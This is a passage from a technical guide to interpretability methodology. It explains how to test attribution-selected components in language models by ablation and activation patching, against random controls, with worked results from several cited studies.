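| Claim | Condition | Sign that it fails |
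|---|---|---|
| The edit changed the output | The same model and output measure apply to both inputs | Repeating a run gives a different output, or the measure names a different answer for each input |
| The edit has this effect in general | The effect holds across independent pairs | It shrinks or changes direction on new texts |
| The factor caused the change | The factor edit has a larger effect than control edits | Rewording changes the output about as much |
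| The factor caused the change | Only the factor differs between the two texts | The effect disappears when the rest of the text stays fixed |
| The component carried the effect | Scores predict interventions to within a small fraction of the output change | The measured $\varepsilon/\lvert\Delta y\rvert$ is as large as the share credited to the component |
| The component carried the effect | Later layers do not cancel its contribution | Its direct score is large but its total effect is near zero |
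| The component carried the effect | Its effect does not depend on the direction of patching | Removing it from the original and adding it to the counterfactual give very different effects |
| The component has no effect | No other component does the same work | Removing two components together does far more than the sum of removing each |
| The component has no effect | It is not an inactive backup | Its ablation effect grows once the primary components are gone |
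| The list of components is complete | Low-ranked components have little joint effect | Patching random groups of them changes the output |

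## Testing the result by intervention

An attribution difference identifies components that may carry the effect of an edit. To test whether they do, the analyst changes those components while the model runs and measures how the output changes. The test needs input pairs that weren't used to select the components, because components chosen to fit certain pairs will usually fit them whether or not they fit others.

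### The procedure

1. Split the matched pairs into two groups. Choose components on the first group, then fix the list.
2. On the second group, ablate all the chosen components in one run on each input. Measure how much of the output change remains.
3. Patch the same components together, from the original run into the counterfactual run and the other way round. Measure how far each patch moves the output.
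4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with many random sets that have the same number of components of the same kind in each layer.
5. Without changing the list, test it on new wording, on new values of the factor and on another task that should depend on the factor.

The effect of an intervention should be measured on a logit difference, not a single logit. Oskin points out that ablation reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation layer divides by a smaller number and the logits rise together. In publicly available models, the change in the predicted token's logit and the change in its margin over the next-highest logit had opposite signs in up to 45% of cases. A logit difference cancels a shift that all logits share, but not the change in scale.

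### Removal and recovery

Li and colleagues call the removal score *shrink* and the recovery score *match*. Shrink is 1 minus the fraction of the output change that remains after ablation. To compute match, they divide the gap between a patch's effect and the full output change by the full change, then subtract the result from 1.

Match has two versions, one for each direction of patching. With $v_H$ for the outputs of the chosen components, the two patches move the output by

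$$\Gamma_1 = y\big(x' \mid \mathrm{do}(v_H = v_H(x))\big) - y(x'), \qquad \Gamma_2 = y(x) - y\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(v_H = v_H(x'))\big),$$

and each gives its own match score.

Li and colleagues patch in averages over several prompts instead of values from one partner, and usually report the mean of the two match scores. The mean can hide a low score in one direction, so a report should also give both scores separately.

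The two tests can give completely different results. In each of the three small networks below, the output is 3 on the original input and 1 on the counterfactual.

| What the tested component does | Output after ablation | Shrink | Output after patching into the counterfactual | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies the output, 3 or 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Multiplies another component's output by 1 on both inputs | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
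| Supplies the output, but a backup supplies the same value if the component is silent | 3 and 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The component in the second row is necessary to the network, like a switch, but it holds no information about the factor. An analyst who only ablated components would mistake it for the carrier of the effect and miss the real carrier in the third row.

### Comparing with random sets

Ablating almost any component does some damage, so a drop of 0.2 means little until the analyst knows how much ablating random components lowers the signal. One random set isn't enough, because results vary between sets. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), an audit of how fine-tuning makes language models rely on the text they are given, scored components by direct attribution at one layer. Ablating the highest-scoring ones lowered the signal of interest by 0.174.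 Ablating 100 matched random sets lowered it by an average of 0.141, with a standard deviation of 0.108, so the selected components did no better than chance. A single random set one standard deviation below the average would have lowered the signal by only 0.033, making the selected components look about five times as important as random ones. Ablating a separate group of attention heads, which the audit had found by causal tests, lowered the signal by 0.638, more than any of the 100 random sets did.

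The random sets also have to resemble the selected one. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which examines evidence about whether a model's explanations reflect how it reached its answers, reports that the top 24 components recovered 2.42 times as much of an effect as random ones. The paper argues that this could happen just because some components matter for producing any fluent text, and it calls for control components of the same kind from the same layers. It also set two conditions in advance for a separate subset of the data: the effect had to be at least twice its standard deviation, and the top components had to be at least twice as effective as the random ones. The result failed both, with an effect of 0.57 standard deviations and a ratio of 1.85.

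Random sets are still a weak control. A stricter one uses components that score highly without any contrast. For example, Friedman and Song compared their selected nodes with nodes chosen by influence alone.

### Counting symbols in Pythia-410M

Li and colleagues carried out the most complete version of this procedure in the symbol-counting experiment described earlier. Each prompt contains a total of 200 Bs and Cs, then 50 As, then a request to choose between the words "various" and "successful". The As keep the text just before the question the same in every prompt. The researchers increased the number of Bs from 50 to 150 in each of four orderings: all Bs first, all Cs first, alternating until one symbol runs out, and random.

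The search for heads first ranks the model's 384 attention heads by the size of their attribution difference and keeps the top 192. It then ablates and patches each of these separately and keeps the best 48. From these it builds a set by repeatedly adding the head that most improves the average of shrink and match for the whole set. The goal is a set of at most 12 heads with a shrink of at least 0.85 and a match of at least 0.70. All interventions act on the heads' outputs at the last token of the prompt.

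| Ordering | Change in output | Heads | Shrink | Match | Shrink, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.239 | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 | 0.020 |
| All Cs first | 1.965 | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 | 0.043 |
| Alternating | 1.659 | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 | 0.061 |
| Random | 3.184 | 6 to 8 | 0.866 | 0.823 | 0.069 |

The selected heads removed between 65.5% and 91.6% of the effect. The search failed when the Cs came first, because even 12 heads didn't shrink the effect by the required amount. In that case, the effect was spread over many heads. The first head removed 14.2% of it, four heads 46.3%, eight heads 59.8% and twelve heads 65.5%, so the total was still rising when the search reached its limit.

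Li and colleagues used separate batches of prompts for choosing heads and for testing them, but in three of the orderings only one prompt exists for each count, so both batches consist of copies of it. They also tested the same heads on three new pairs of counts, such as 25 and 175, which is a better check because the search had not used those counts. Across the orderings, average shrink ranged from 0.612 to 0.839 and match from 0.689 to 0.874.

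A search through hundreds of heads might also find a set that fits by luck. To measure this risk, they repeated the entire search 99 times, each time randomly swapping the high-count and low-count labels within pairs. None of the repetitions did as well as the real search, which gives a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 repetitions. Only the random ordering has enough distinct prompts for this test.

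The attribution ranking did well without the search. Taking the same number of heads from the top of the list removed slightly more of the effect in every ordering but recovered less. With the Cs first, for example, shrink was 0.704 instead of 0.655, and match was 0.648 instead of 0.759. The attribution ranking also beat a ranking made by patching heads one at a time, with a combined shrink and match of 1.611 against 1.520 in the random ordering. That comparison slightly favours attribution, because the patching ranking used only one direction and could choose only from the 192 heads that attribution had shortlisted.

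### Other orderings and other answers

The heads that carry the effect in one ordering often fail to carry it in another. Li and colleagues took eight heads from each of four orderings and patched them in the other three. The match ranged from −0.84 to +0.89.

A small denominator can make a score negative. In an earlier run with sets of different sizes, heads chosen on random orderings scored −0.912 when all the Bs came first. The full change in that ordering is only 0.239, so the patched output missed its target by $1.912 \times 0.239 \approx 0.46$. In the random ordering, where the full change is 3.184, the same miss would still give a score of 0.86. The heads do overshoot when the Bs come first, but by less in logits than the score suggests.

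The result also depends on the answer words. For "cat" and "dog", the heads chosen with "various" and "successful" removed 38.2% of the effect, while a new search found heads that removed 64.2%. Li and colleagues tried 256 randomly chosen pairs of words in each ordering, and the original heads met both thresholds in only 6.0% of the 1,024 cases. Much of what the test found is therefore specific to how the count affects one pair of words, and the heads don't hold a general count that the model uses for any purpose.

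### From symbols to sentences

The last step used a task with right answers. The model reads 16 reports about an item, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", both of which support "open". Either 4 or 12 of the reports support the first state. Each state word appears eight times in every prompt, so the model can't find the majority by counting words. It then answers yes or no when asked whether more reports indicate "open" than "closed", and again with the states reversed. Pythia-410M answered 77.2% correctly on state words and phrasings that Li and colleagues had kept out of the selection.

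They chose eight heads using only strings of symbols with "yes" and "no" as the answers, then ablated them on the reports.

| Ablated heads | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Shrink | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight chosen on reports | 15.2 | 0.734 | 0.766 |
| Eight chosen on symbols | 8.2 | 0.428 | 0.463 |
| Eight random heads from the same layers | 0.8 | 0.059 | 0.072 |

The fall was ten times as large as for random heads, which is good evidence that the two tasks share components. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the tasks share a way of weighing evidence, because both end in "yes" or "no" and the heads might only help to write those words. Repeating the test on the reports with different answer words would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

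In a larger version of the experiment, ablating heads chosen on symbols lowered accuracy by 7.4 points in Pythia-410M, 8.6 in Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2. The GPT-2 result is harder to interpret because that model answered both versions of the question correctly only 45.8% of the time. A rule based only on the order of the states in the question, without using the reports, would score 50%.

### How well scores and interventions agree elsewhere

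*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* compares each edit's attribution score with the effect of ablating that edit. Two models judged who was at fault in a personal dispute, with or without a hint in the prompt that the person who wrote the account was in the wrong. The hint lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but the model mentioned it in only 113 of the 500 responses that the researchers checked. To find where the hint acts, they kept the written response fixed and trained a small network to edit the residual stream at each token, so that the model given one prompt would predict words as if it had the other. Integrated gradients then divided the improvement in these predictions among the edits.

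For each response, they removed the five edits with the largest scores and five random edits, one at a time. The median rank correlation between an edit's score and the effect of removing it was 0.58 in Gemma-4-E4B and 0.68 in the DeepSeek model. Ranking the edits by size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so the scores improved on size by only 0.22 and 0.15. Choosing half of the edits for their extreme scores also tends to raise the correlation.

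These edits belong to the added network, which reproduced only 47.8% of the hint's effect on the DeepSeek model's predictions. The researchers therefore used the scores to form hypotheses. High scores clustered on the question and on filler such as indents and line breaks, so the researchers patched the activations at those tokens in the unmodified models. The patches recovered a substantial part of the hint's influence and sometimes changed the final answer.

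*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* compares the layers that gradient-based attribution and activation patching select in Qwen3-4B. The prompts state a time horizon and ask the model to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Patching on 71 pairs gave the largest effects for attention in layer 24, the MLPs in layers 35 and 31, and attention in layer 21. Attribution on a separate set of prompts also peaked at layer 24, with a second peak in layers 31 to 35.

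Agreement on particular layers is more informative than the paper's broader claim that four methods converge on layers 17 to 35, because that range covers more than half of the network. The reliability of a chain of reasoning, which is unrelated to time, could also be read from layers 19 to 31 with about 95% accuracy. A layer from which a property can be read isn't necessarily a good place to change it. Time preference was easiest to read at layer 26, but adding a vector to the residual stream shifted the model's choices most at layers 19 to 22.

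In their study of negation, Yoon and colleagues compared selected components with matched random sets. They ranked neurons by attribution patching and attention heads by how much their attention changed when "not" entered the question. They used training pairs to choose five heads and 256 neurons. On held-out pairs where the model had correctly changed its answer, they set these components to the values they had without negation and measured how far the model's preference between the two answers moved back.

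| Components restored | Gemma 3-12B: selected | Gemma 3-12B: random | Gemma 3-4B: selected | Gemma 3-4B: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five heads | 21.4% | 2.1% | 29.5% | 12.0% |
| 256 neurons | 24.7% | 0.1% | 22.0% | −0.3% |
| Both | 35.2% | 2.2% | 36.5% | 12.0% |

In the larger model, restoring both groups moved the preference by 35.2%, less than the 46.1% sum of their separate effects. In the smaller model, restoring the selected heads had a larger effect than restoring the neurons, but five random heads from the same layers already moved the preference by 12.0%. Only the remaining 17.5 points or so are specific to the selected heads, slightly less than the neurons' effect.

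Yoon and colleagues also tested whether the selected components transmit the effect of negation. They first removed the average change that negation causes at layer 24 of the larger model, and the model returned to its original answer in 56.6% of cases. They then set the selected heads and neurons, which come after layer 24, to their normal values under negation. The share of original answers fell to 17.4%, 39.3 percentage points lower than with random components. The signal at layer 24 therefore has much of its effect through the selected components.

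### Late layers get too much credit

Suppose an early head finds the answer and stores it in a form the output projection doesn't read, and a late head converts it into the answer direction. The late head gets a direct score of 3 and the early head gets 0, but ablating either one lowers the logit difference by 3. Direct logit attribution favours late layers because, as Oskin describes, a prediction doesn't take the form the output projection reads until the last few layers.

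The audit of context grounding found that the highest-scoring components depended on where it measured their contributions. They were in layers 19 to 21 when it measured at layer 21, and in layers 10 to 15 when it measured at layer 15. In four models, none of the highest-scoring components were among the eight heads that had passed causal tests. An analyst can check for this dependence by repeating the scoring at two or three depths. If the top components move with the measuring point, the ranking mostly reflects how close components are to that point.

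Direct scores can also select too many components. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies a transformer that finds formulas to fit data, built sets of components from direct logit attribution and from patching. Attribution consistently gave larger sets, and the paper found no principled cutoff for the ranking.

Direct scores can still be used within a layer. McGrath and colleagues found that these scores agreed with ablation mainly in late layers, so they are a reasonable guide to which late component matters most, but a poor one for comparing late components with early ones.

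### What a failed test means

If ablating the selected components barely changes the output, the scores may be wrong, as with the components that did no better than 100 random sets. Redundancy can produce the same result, because another component may perform the same function or take over after the ablation. The intervention may also have put the model into a state it never reaches on ordinary text, in which case the size of the effect doesn't show what the component normally does.

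Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured this last problem for input tokens. They called an altered text unusual if the model gave it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. In an instruction-tuned Gemma-2b, replacing the highest-scoring tokens with a mask symbol made 94.8% of the texts unusual, compared with 1.4% to 8.3% when another language model filled the gaps. In a version fine-tuned on the task, no combination of replacement and attribution method made more than 2.3% unusual, so an intervention that disrupts one model can be harmless in another. The ranking of attribution methods also depended on the replacement, and stayed consistent only when a language model filled the gaps.

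*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) blanked out the heart's ventricle in ultrasound videos to test whether a model used it. Blanking it in two frames led to the opposite conclusion from blanking it in the whole clip. Filling the region with zeros also created a black patch, and the model could react to the patch itself.

Trying several replacement values is the simplest safeguard. Li and colleagues tested eight combinations, which included zero, averages and values from other prompts. The lowest shrink was between 0.52 and 0.81, depending on the ordering, and the lowest match was between 0.57 and 0.84. The effect therefore doesn't depend on setting the heads to zero, although some combinations would have missed the thresholds.

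The test may also be too weak to detect anything. *What Would Falsify It?* found that one of its methods, attribution over a whole sequence, failed to locate a circuit known to exist. An analyst should run the test on a known case first, because a test that fails there can't provide evidence against a new candidate.

| Result | Likely reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink and match both close to random sets | The scores don't track effects, or the test is too weak | Run the same test on a known circuit |
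| High match, low shrink | Other components do the same work | Ablate the suspected backups as well |
| High shrink, low match | The model needs the component, but the component doesn't carry the factor | Ablate it on unrelated text and look for the same damage |
| Both scores rise steadily as the list grows | The effect is spread over many components | Extend the list and report the whole curve |
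| Zero and average values give different results | Zero puts the model in an unusual state | Patch values from the matched input instead |

More than one set of components can pass the test. Oskin searched twice for a small set that could produce a prediction with every other component at that position set to zero. One search started from the most important components and the other from random ones. Both searches usually succeeded, but in about a fifth of the cases where both did, the two sets had no component in common.

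### A model report

To judge a result, readers need the edit, the measurement, the divisor and the tests together. The table lists all four for Li and colleagues' experiment with symbols in random order.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-410M, unmodified, 384 attention heads |
| What changed | The number of Bs among 200 symbols, from 50 to 150. The positions of the Bs changed too |
| Output measured | Logit of "various" minus logit of "successful". Average change 3.184, with a standard deviation of 0.097 over five runs |
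| Control edit | Switching from alternating to random order at equal counts moved the output by 0.321 with 50 Bs and 1.846 with 150 |
| Attribution score | Each head's output at the last token, projected onto the answer direction without the final normalisation divisor. Heads ranked by the size of the average signed difference |
| Rescaling | None for attribution scores. Intervention effects divided by the change in output |
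| Selection | 6 to 8 heads, chosen on 48 prompts per count |
| Ablation | Shrink 0.866 on 96 other prompts per count, against 0.069 for random heads from the same layers |
| Patching | Match 0.813 from 150 Bs into 50 and 0.833 in reverse. Random heads scored 0.061 in the first direction |
| New counts | Shrink 0.786 and match 0.811 |
| Other orderings | Match 0.695 for alternating symbols, 0.428 with Cs first and −0.912 with Bs first |
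| Supported claim | At the last token, these heads carry most of the effect of this edit on this pair of words when the order is random |
| Still open | Whether the model responds to the number of Bs or to their positions, and whether other sets would do as well. Two of the selected sets shared only 5 of the 9 heads they contained between them |
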